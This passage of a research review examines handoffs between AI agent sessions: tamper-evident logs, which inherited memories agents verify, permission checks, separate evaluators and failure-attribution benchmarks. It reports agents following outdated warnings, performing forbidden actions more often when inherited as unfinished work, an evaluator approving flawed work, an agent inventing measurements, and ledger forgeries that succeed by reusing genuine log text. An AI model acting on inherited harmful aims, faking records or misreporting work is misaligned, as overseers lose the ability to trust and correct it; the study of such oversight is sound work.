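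How much the objection about bypassing matters depends on how the company sets up the agent's access. Dai and colleagues conducted the 84 GPT-5.5 runs on a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded. They also gave a model the checking rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that the software would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line repair let each ledger entry count as evidence for only one log entry. It stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness.

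Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, but the model's provider keeps its own copy of each call. All 708 copies from the GPT-5.5 runs matched the ledger exactly. These copies contain only the traffic with the model, so they can't reveal a change to the staging server.

A record that an agent can bypass is still useful because a single entry may refute a false claim, but the record can't support a claim that nothing else happened. A company could therefore reserve the strictest controls for the few actions that would do the most damage. In the migration, it could let the agent read files freely but allow it to deploy code and delete tables only through a service that keeps its own log.

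Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

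## Which inherited claims successors choose to check

Most handoffs contain more claims than a session has time to verify, so the successor has to check a few and accept the rest. Even if a note links every claim to its source, the links can't help the successor catch a false claim unless it opens them.

A working link also doesn't show that a claim still holds. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for deciding which memories still apply when an agent returns to a task, gives the example of a booking confirmation that is still genuine and traceable after somebody cancels the booking. The system therefore checks separately where a statement came from, whether it still applies, and whether the returning agent may use it.

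### Six memories and two checks

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests which memories agents verify when they can't verify all of them. The agent works for an invented software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions, each with a source record in an archive. According to one memory, discounts attracted new customers but hurt renewals, and should not be used again. On day 76 the agent learns that a competitor has cut prices and that two of its own company's metrics are falling. It can then request the source records for up to two memories. On day 79 the competitor cuts prices again, and the agent must choose one of five responses.

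In half of the episodes, the warning about discounts was out of date. A re-analysis on day 68 had found an error in the renewals figure. The warning had been withdrawn and discounts approved as a response to price competition, but nobody had updated the memory. An agent that asked for the warning's source record would receive both the original and the correction, so one check was enough to discover the change.

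The primary run had 1,800 episodes, using three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. When the memory contained the warning, agents chose to check that memory in 20.1% of episodes. Picking two of the six memories at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, agents checked the same memory in 66.9% of episodes. A warning about a memory's limits may make it look as if somebody has already examined the matter, but the experiment doesn't establish why agents skipped it.

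Agents that didn't check an outdated warning usually followed it. When agents chose their own checks, 116 of 150 decisions (77.3%) followed the outdated warning. All 32 agents that had read the correction made the choice it approved, compared with 2 of the 118 that hadn't. Nakayashiki then reassigned one of each agent's two checks to the outdated warning, regardless of what the agent had requested, and the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150.

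The effect depended on which record agents received. In a later run, correct decisions rose from 24 to 145 of 150 when agents received the critical record, but only to 35 when they received an irrelevant one. The main result also held for ten other models, which went from 92 to 247 correct decisions out of 250. In a second scenario, about choosing a supplier, correct decisions rose from 36 to 146 of 150 after Nakayashiki fixed a mistake in the original text.

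Models differed widely in how often they checked inherited claims, and the same model's rate could change between runs or scenarios. In the primary run, Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 never checked the outdated warning, while Sonnet 5 checked it 76% of the time. Sonnet 5's rate fell to 36% in a later run of the same scenario. Haiku 4.5 checked the equivalent memory in every episode of the corrected supplier scenario.

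The outdated warning made agents too cautious, keeping them from using a discount the company now allowed. Nakayashiki also tested the opposite error, a memory that left out a restriction still in force. Agents checked that memory in 98 of 150 episodes, and in 32 of the 150 they chose the forbidden discount. This error was less common, but in many real jobs it would be more dangerous.

### Changing what agents check

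Agents ranked the warning low, so they reached it only when they had checks left over. The table shows the results when Nakayashiki varied the number of checks.

| Checks allowed | Agents checked the warning | Random choice would check it | Gain in correct decisions from supplying the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
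| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories "that state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions" worked even better than raising the number of checks from two to four. However, Nakayashiki tested it in a different version of the scenario, in which three memories stated limits and one of the three was out of date. With two checks, the share of agents that reached the outdated memory rose from 10.0% to 99.7%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. With one check, a similar instruction to prefer the oldest memories made no difference.

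The successful instruction points agents to limits that could affect their decision, but it doesn't identify which limit is outdated. When agents had only one check, they picked the outdated limit 43.7% of the time, not much above the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three limits. The test also favored the instruction because the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action. If another kind of memory had been outdated instead, agents following the instruction could have used both checks on limits that were still correct.

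Showing agents how recent each source was did not clearly help. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory. Three of the six memories had newer records, including the outdated warning. The share of agents that checked the warning fell from 19.3% to 15.3%, which is well within chance, while more agents checked one of the other updated memories. Agents could tell from the date that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered. The prompt may also have weakened the cue, because it told agents that the archive would return the original record.

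A follow-up study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), suggests that agents mostly check the evidence behind whatever they already plan to do. Agents could make only one check. With no instruction, 88.3% of checks went to the memory that supported the current plan and 1.7% to the one that could have changed the decision. In another test, a single character in the prompt showed which of two plans was active. Agents checked the discount memory 88.0% of the time when the discount plan was active and 10.0% when the other plan was active.

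The follow-up also compared ways of directing an agent to a particular memory. On six models, 91.2% of checks went to the right memory when the agent was given a description of the kind of record to look for, compared with 56.2% when it was given only the memory's ID. On nine other models, the difference was 7 percentage points and not statistically clear. Adding the ID to the description could make results worse. Opus 5 checked the right memory in 40 of 40 episodes with the description alone, but in 2 of 40 when the ID followed it.

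Redirecting the check didn't always improve the decision. When the warning was out of date, the description took Opus 5 from no correct decisions to all correct, but it lowered Claude Fable 5.1's rate of correct decisions by 32 points. Harness designers should therefore test the exact wording of such an instruction on the model that will read it, and measure the decisions as well as the checks.

These experiments are artificial in several ways. The agent has only six memories, one request always uncovers the correction, and no further checks are possible after day 76. In the episodes with the outdated warning, no agent was planning a discount on day 76. A discount became attractive only when the competitor cut prices again, after the agent had used its checks. A real successor could often look up the warning at that point, so it makes sense to save some checks until the next action is clear.

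Nakayashiki wrote the outdated memories and doesn't estimate how often real ones go out of date. If warnings rarely change, leaving them unchecked could be a reasonable use of limited time. The 77.3% is therefore the error rate when a warning is out of date and checks are scarce, not the share of inherited decisions that are wrong. Nakayashiki also ran all the replications.

### Outdated conclusions and model size

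Nakayashiki's agents couldn't see the correction until they requested it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested models that already had all the evidence they needed. In one example, a model has to identify the highest spending category. Groceries has entries of $40 and $30, and dining has entries of $50, $25 and $40, so dining is higher, at $115 compared with $70. An older note lists groceries as highest, which was true before the later dining entries arrived.

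The models answered such questions given the evidence alone, given the evidence and a correct conclusion from earlier work, and given both followed by up to 32 copies of an outdated conclusion. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 family. Model names include the size in billions of parameters, and the last two columns show results with 32 copies of the outdated conclusion.

| Model | Correct with evidence alone | Correct with a correct conclusion added | Correct with outdated copies added too | Chose the outdated answer |
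|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% | 45% |
| 1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 51% |
| 4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| 14B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the 1.7B model did worse with everything it inherited than with the evidence alone. The smallest model chose the outdated answer almost as often as the 1.7B model, but it was less accurate to begin with and gained about as much from the correct conclusion as it lost to the outdated one. Hu and Ramachandran call the range in which inheritance does more harm than good a "danger band".

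The band is probably not a fixed range of sizes. In the Llama family, the inheritance harmed the smallest model too, and the 8B model held up on counting tasks but not on harder sums. Position also mattered, as the 1.7B model benefited from its inheritance when the outdated copies came first instead of last. On two question-answering benchmarks based on real text, no model did significantly worse with the full inheritance than with the evidence alone.

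The larger models were reliable only because they also had the correct conclusion. When the researchers removed it but left the evidence and the outdated copies, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. It had apparently been comparing the two conclusions rather than adding up the numbers again. This result matters more for handoffs than the band does, because a note usually contains only one version of each claim. All of these models are much smaller than frontier models, and few real notes repeat a mistake 32 times. But the frontier models in Nakayashiki's study also tended to follow an outdated memory when no other information they had contradicted it.

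Giving models only the correct conclusion worked best on all three datasets. The researchers knew which conclusion was correct, so this is an upper limit on what a predecessor could achieve by tidying its notes. Still, a predecessor that revises a conclusion can remove the old one from the working note, as long as the full record keeps it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A successor can compare the expected benefit of a check with its cost. The check is worth making when

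p × H × d > c

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, H is the harm from acting on it if it is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and c is the time or money the check takes. H and c have to be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes.

The table applies the rule to the first three claims in the migration note. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Check | Chance wrong | Harm | Chance of revealing the error | Expected benefit | Cost |
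|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All 212 tests pass | Re-run the tests | 10% | $400 | 90% | $36 | $2 |
| (b) The fix is live on staging | Ask the server for its version | 20% | $1,000 | 95% | $190 | $1 |
| (b) The fix is live on staging | Re-run the tests | 20% | $1,000 | 0% | $0 | $2 |
| (c) The vendor allows 100 requests a second | Read the vendor's page | 30% | $100 | 80% | $24 | $5 |
| (c) The vendor allows 100 requests a second | Send a burst of requests | 30% | $100 | 20% | $6 | $40 |

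The successor should first query the server for its version, then re-run the tests, then read the vendor's page. Claim (c) is the most likely to be wrong, but it comes last because a mistake would do little harm. Re-running the tests is a good check of claim (a) but is useless for checking claim (b). The burst of requests is counted as a $40 cost because it might break the vendor's terms, so it isn't worth doing even though the number is doubtful.

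A claim can become more likely to be wrong as it ages. If each day there is a 5% chance that a colleague replaces the version on the staging server, the chance that somebody has replaced it after two weeks is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The successor should therefore consider a claim's age, as well as how careful the predecessor seems to have been, when estimating whether the claim is wrong.

The harm from an error depends on what the successor is about to do. An error in claim (c) is harmless while the successor edits documentation, but it matters once the successor starts sending orders to the vendor. The instruction that worked in Nakayashiki's experiment roughly applies this idea by directing agents to memories that could rule out an action they are considering.

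The rule depends on accurate estimates, and a model may underestimate the chance of error in a claim that sounds settled. A harness could improve these estimates by recording how often each type of claim turns out to be wrong. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a check often reports errors that don't exist, the time spent investigating them should count as part of the effort the check requires.

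### An inherited plan is not permission

Claim (d), that Maria Lindqvist approved deleting the old table, needs different treatment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the approval is missing or doesn't apply, a wrongful deletion would cause $200,000 in damage, and asking Lindqvist would reveal the problem 99% of the time. The expected benefit of asking is $3,960, and the cost is perhaps $10 of Lindqvist's time.

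The rule gives the right answer here, but it doesn't account for the need for permission. If the successor put the chance of a problem at one in a million, the expected benefit of asking would fall to 20 cents and the rule would recommend deleting the table without asking. The successor would still need permission, and believing that Lindqvist probably approved doesn't provide it, however confident the successor is in the note.

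Agents don't reliably make this distinction. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents respond to a harmful request and to the same aim presented as work already in progress. The study used 20 simulated workplace tasks and counted only forbidden actions that the agents carried out. Across the four models in the main comparison, agents took such actions in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, 10–90% of direct harmful requests, and 40–95% of cases where they inherited the same harmful aim as unfinished work.

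Every model carried out the forbidden action more often when it inherited the task than when it was asked directly, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose from 40% to 85%. Qwen3.8-27B's rate could rise by at most 10 points, since it already complied with 90% of direct requests. A model's refusal of a direct request is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same action when it inherits it from a predecessor.

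The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each model attempted each scenario only once. The inherited version also differed from the direct request in several ways, including the evidence already gathered and the role of the message that contained the request, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent reconfirm its authority when it resumes work by checking who is now giving the instructions, what the current policy allows, and which target and actions the permission covers.

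A signature, or a label like those Zhan and colleagues tested, can show who gave an approval but not whether it still stands. Lindqvist may have changed her mind, or a colleague may have started using the old table again. If she had approved the deletion before Friday, the harness could look up that approval and confirm that nobody had withdrawn it. Otherwise, it should ask her again.

If agents ask for approval every time they resume work, people may get so many requests that they start approving them without reading them. A company can limit the requests to actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people outside the project.

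### A separate evaluator

A developer can also assign checking to a separate agent, so that what gets checked doesn't depend on the successor's choices. In Anthropic's 2026 harness, a planner agent expands a short request into a specification, a generator agent builds the application, and an evaluator agent tests the running application in a web browser.

Before each stage of the build, the generator and evaluator agree on written criteria for completing it. One stage, which covered the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scores the application's depth, functionality, appearance and code. If any score is below its threshold, the stage fails, however highly the generator rates its own work, and the generator receives a list of the faults.

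Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on the game-making program. The single agent's version looked reasonable at first, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that worked, with some faults, but cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison on one request, and the harness also had a planner, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

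At first, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer searched its logs for judgments they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed some bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. Still, Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

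Better models reduced the need for an evaluator. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer moved evaluation from after every stage to the end of the build. A run that produced a music program took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps, including a record button that didn't capture any sound. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. This fits the rule for allocating checks, since a lower chance of error makes each check less valuable.

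Using the same model as both generator and evaluator has advantages. The evaluator starts with an empty context, so it doesn't inherit the reasoning that led the generator to a mistake. It can receive different instructions and test the finished application directly. It is also as capable as the generator, which a cheaper model might not be.

The main argument against using the same model as generator and evaluator is that both copies may make the same mistakes. Suppose an application has 100 faults, and the evaluator misses 50 of them because it shares the generator's misunderstandings. If it catches 80% of the rest, it finds 40 faults. A weaker but different model that catches half of all the faults would find 50. If the shared misunderstandings accounted for only 10 faults, the same model would find 72 and be the better choice. The decision therefore depends on how many mistakes the generator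 and evaluator share, and Anthropic's post doesn't compare its evaluator with one that uses a different model.

In Nakayashiki's results, Opus 5 never checked the outdated warning in the version with three limits when it had two checks and no special instruction. A second copy with the same prompt would probably have shared this habit and skipped the warning too. With the one-sentence instruction, Opus 5 checked it every time. A developer who uses the same model as a checker should give it separate instructions about what to look for, and access to the source records as well as the predecessor's note.

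## Whether auditors find the error when they have the record

Even a complete, unaltered record is useful only if someone can find the error in it. An auditor, meaning any person or program that checks the record for errors, may have to notice that a run failed, find the step that caused the failure, and repair the damage before another session builds on it. Suppose an early session in the migration deletes 40 real orders because it mistakes them for duplicates. Several sessions later, an agent notices that last month's revenue looks too low. It has to trace the shortfall to one command among thousands, restore the orders, and redo every report that used the wrong total.

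An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later.

### Noticing that a run failed

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested several ways of detecting silent failures in 660 runs of tau-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench customer-service tasks. A run succeeded only if it left the database in the right state, and 596 runs failed.

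A language model that read the transcripts labeled 99% of the runs failures, which was usually correct but gave almost no help in identifying the successes. Ranking the runs by the model's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.433, no better than guessing. Ranking them by their number of steps worked much better, at 0.716. The best single signal, at 0.787, was how far the agent model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) were from their usual values in successful runs.

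Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif set their detector to flag 10% of good runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it flags about 95 good runs and 32 failed ones, so about three-quarters of its alerts are false, and it misses 18 failures. If only 10 of the 1,000 fail, 94% of its alerts are false. They therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs a person should review first.

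A successor can often inspect the result directly, which may work better than reading the transcript. In tau-bench, a successful run and a failed one can end with the same message but leave different databases. In the migration, comparing the number of orders in the old and new tables would reveal the 40 missing ones without having to judge the transcript.

When an audit takes place also affects what the auditor can notice. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 auditing methods that work before, during or after a run. It uses 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

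Before a run, an auditor can only check the setup, for example whether the agent has tools it doesn't need. On this task, a language model scored 0.695 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while flagging every tool scored 0.601. In one of the six collections of configurations, the needed tool was always listed first, so a rule that flagged every other tool got a perfect score. An auditor could therefore score well on that collection without judging which tools the agent needs.

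During a run, the results depended on the task. On SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks, a model that used only the size of the run reached an AUROC of 0.794 after the first quarter. But the researchers defined that quarter by the run's eventual length, which a live monitor wouldn't know. The number of steps in the quarter therefore reveals the length of the whole run, and failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter. On tau-bench, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the finished trace.

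### Finding the step that caused it

A failed run can contain many mistakes. In most research on locating them, the target is the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If an agent misreads a price on a web page and another agent uses that price in a calculation, the misreading is the decisive error, even though the wrong answer appears later.

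Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task, with 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the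 decisive steps.

Later methods have done much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. A model marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what happened to them afterward, and then chooses the step whose correction would have saved the run. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent compared it with another table, and the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The first table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA correctly attributed the error to the comparison rather than the retrieval.

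The table shows results on Who&When for DeFA and four of the seven methods it was compared with. All of them used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Repeated halving | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| CockpitHAT | 42.9% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

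DeFA also had the highest exact-step accuracy with two other models, at 48.9% and 50.0%. Its advantage is much smaller for an auditor who will read the surrounding steps anyway. However, the measure in the last column is lenient. Of the 184 logs, 126 have at most ten steps, so a window of three steps on either side can cover most of a log.

Better models have also helped. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 each of those 126 shorter logs whole, it named the decisive step in 45.2% of them. GPT-4o had scored about 13% with the same approach. In repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. GLM-5.2 did far worse when it read whole logs in the DeFA comparison. Its overall score was 17.9%, so it was right on at most 26% of the shorter logs, even if it got all 58 longer ones wrong. The gap that remains on the shorter logs must come from the model, the prompt or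 the way the two teams prepared the logs.

Finding the exact step is still difficult on longer jobs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), another method that traces errors through a run, found the critical step in 24.41% of failures on SWE-Bench Pro, where runs averaged about 120 steps. That is far better than picking a step at random, but an auditor relying on it would still look at the wrong step about three times in four.

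High scores can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always picked the last step as the error was right 67 to 96% of the time on three groups of tau-bench runs. In most of these failures, the agent had stopped before finishing and no single step had ruined the run, so the benchmark's labels marked the point where the agent stopped. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

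Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. On Who&When, such rules score only 12 to 16%, and DeFA scores well above that. The original 2025 methods mostly did not, and on the longer logs the best of them did worse than always blaming the last step.

### Finding every error in a trace

An auditor may need to find more than one error. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software, in which human annotators marked 841 errors. Models had to give both the location and the type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

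Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report 61.6% on the research traces and 63.8% on the software traces. Their method judges each model call and tool call separately, then the run as a whole. In one example, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. Both the separate checks and the overall check found the invented answer. The separate checks also found a badly formed tool call, while the overall check also found that the agent had retrieved nothing relevant and kept repeating failed actions.

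The same model, GPT-5.4, scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it had to read each trace in one go. Some traces, including 22.6% of the software traces, didn't fit in its context window. This is strong evidence for dividing a long record into parts before asking a model to audit it.

But the scores of 61.6% and 63.8% measure the share of reported errors that matched a human label, so they don't count errors the method missed. Since the average trace has five to six errors, an auditor could score 100% by reporting one obvious error per trace and missing the rest. The authors also work for the company Deepchecks and evaluated their own framework.

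The labels are sometimes inconsistent too. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators sometimes blamed the model call that wrote the arguments and sometimes the tool call that failed because of them. An auditor that always blamed the model call would lose points for some correct answers.

### Recording every transfer of state

Better records might make errors easier to find. Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that writes a record whenever information moves, such as when a web page enters the context, a summary replaces old messages, or one agent delegates work to another. They call these movements state transfers and distinguish eight kinds.

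They tested it on 240 runs. Half were normal, and the other half were the 120 runs with planted faults from their error-tracing test, 20 for each of six kinds:

- text from outside gave the agent instructions and lied about its own source;
- compaction dropped or reworded a user's constraint;
- a memory gained more authority than its source had;
- an agent reused an old approval after a rollback;
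- a rollback restored the files but left old content in the model server's cache;
- a subagent exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted information.

The researchers compared their records with a log of only tool calls and with a standard trace of the agent's activity in OpenTelemetry format. The last column shows the share of faulty runs in which software traced the error to the correct step.

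| Record | Faulty runs caught | Normal runs flagged | Correct step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard trace caused so many false alarms because it didn't record approvals, which made permitted actions look the same as forbidden ones. The fixed checks, which compare values such as hashes and identifiers without calling a model, missed the error in ten runs. In all ten, compaction had paraphrased a constraint but left the identifiers intact. Auditors with the full record found the error in eight of them.

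Removing the links between passages cut the number of faulty runs traced correctly from 118 to 58. Removing only the records of approvals and server caches cut it to 78, and removing only the comparisons of text before and after each rewrite cut it to 100.

The losses were therefore 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to 118. They also match the sizes of the fault groups. Three kinds of fault involve misleading or untrusted sources (60 runs), two involve approvals or caches (40), and one involves rewriting (20, of which auditors with the full record caught 18). This suggests that each group of fields let auditors find the faults it was designed for but did not help them find the others.

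That close match is also the study's main weakness. The 98.3% is good evidence that the records work as intended, but it doesn't show that they would catch 98.3% of real errors. A predecessor that misunderstands the task, or writes a test that searches the wrong table, might not trigger any of these checks. There were no false alarms in the 120 normal runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be 2 or 3%.

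Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem in CatchBench and handled it more strictly. They planted faults in real runs and set five conditions for treating the results as evidence. Two of the conditions were that a simple rule looking for traces of the editing must fail to find the faults, and that people must confirm the faults are realistic. In the first set, such a rule found every planted fault. The second set removed those traces but still hadn't met all the conditions. The researchers published both sets but gave them no weight in their conclusions.

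The records add little work for the harness. Seven kinds of transfer took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record and check, and compaction took 81.6. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers would use about half a megabyte and take less than a tenth of a second. These times exclude any checks that call a model, and the size excludes the full text that the records point to. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge they haven't measured the overhead of checking constraints with a model, or how well it would work on real failures.

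### When part of the record is hidden

A successor rarely reads the full record of its predecessor's work. The harness may show a long series of commands as one action, such as "migrated the orders", or show only what a subagent reported back. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested whether models that had judged a run correctly would still do so when parts of it were hidden.

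Seven models judged about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks. Depending on the case, they judged whether a single step was correct, judged whether an agent's actions were safe, or chose between two runs. They judged each case with the usual record, with part of it hidden, and with the hidden part restored, while the run and the question stayed the same.

When the researchers replaced a series of operations with one summary action, the model lost 31.0% of its correct judgments, meaning that it changed to a wrong answer or no longer gave a usable one. It lost 30.9% when they hid a subagent's work and 20.3% when they removed earlier history.

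A successor that gets a wrong answer may accept bad work, while one that gets no answer knows to look further. The table shows what happened to initially correct judgments when one action represented several operations.

| Method of judging | Became wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Identify the supporting evidence first | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Identify the evidence, then review the judgment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

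Asking for evidence made models less likely to give a wrong answer, but much more likely to give no answer at all. Each method started from a different set of correct judgments, so the comparison isn't exact. For a handoff, the extra caution is worthwhile only if the successor can retrieve the missing steps. Otherwise it may spend a lot of time without reaching a conclusion.

Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, the researchers varied what they restored. Asking again with the same evidence recovered 23 to 33% of the lost judgments, so some of the original losses probably came from ordinary inconsistency. Restoring only the names and order of the actions recovered 34 to 54%, while restoring everything recovered 74 to 83%. A log that lists which tools an agent used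 but omits their inputs and results is therefore a poor substitute for the full trace.

The experiment doesn't show how well auditors cope with real summaries, because the researchers imitated compaction by replacing part of the history with a marker. A summary written by a model might preserve the crucial detail, or it might contain a false statement that misleads the auditor more than a gap would. Even with the usual record, many of the models judged poorly, and the study's main figures count only the cases they initially got right.

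### Repairing the work before it spreads

A successor can repair some failures without finding their cause. When an agent stops early, for example, its successor can often finish the job. In Naagarajan and Streif's tau-bench runs, only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) contained a change that provably made the goal unreachable. For most of the others, knowing what remained to be done would have been more useful than knowing which step caused the failure.

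With the same agent, that share was 2.3% on retail tasks and 36.4% on airline tasks. On telecom tasks in tau2-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, it was 87.4%. The 40 deleted orders belong in this group because finishing the migration would not restore them. The successor has to find the deletion, recover the orders from a backup, and identify everything that depended on them.

Retrying without diagnosing the error may not help. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which blind retries repeated the same underlying errors. In another experiment they cite, agents had the most trouble recovering when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data with no error message, because they trusted the data. A successor that resumes from a saved checkpoint therefore needs at least a rough idea of where the error began, so that it can choose a checkpoint from before that point.

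An exact diagnosis may be unnecessary if each stage leaves a result that someone can inspect. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system for investigating software outages that divides each investigation into four logged stages. Engineers can identify the stage that went wrong, correct it and continue from there. In the migration, the stages might be exporting the orders, removing duplicates, importing them and comparing the totals. If the count is right after the export but 40 too low after the duplicates are removed, the successor knows to repeat the second stage.

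Some evidence suggests that diagnoses lead to better work. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's findings to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for later ones. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 method that found the right step only 36.2% of the time, but whose tested fixes improved task success by an average of 22.4%. An imperfect auditor can be useful if someone tests each proposed fix before relying on it.

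Neither result measures how often a successor repairs an inherited error in time, which requires noticing the failure, finding the step that caused it, and fixing it. If an auditor noticed 63% of failures, roughly the rate implied by Naagarajan and Streif's figures, and found the exact step in 53% of those, as DeFA did on Who&When, it would locate the error in only about a third of all failures, and the repair could still fail. The two rates come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why a high score at one stage may have a modest effect on the final work.

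These experiments used benchmarks, recorded runs or planted faults, and Shah and Kathrotia list tests on live systems as future work. A company could run such a test by randomly assigning similar jobs to handoffs with or without auditable records. It could then count the errors that reached later sessions and measure how long each one lasted and how much time people and agents spent on checking and repairs.
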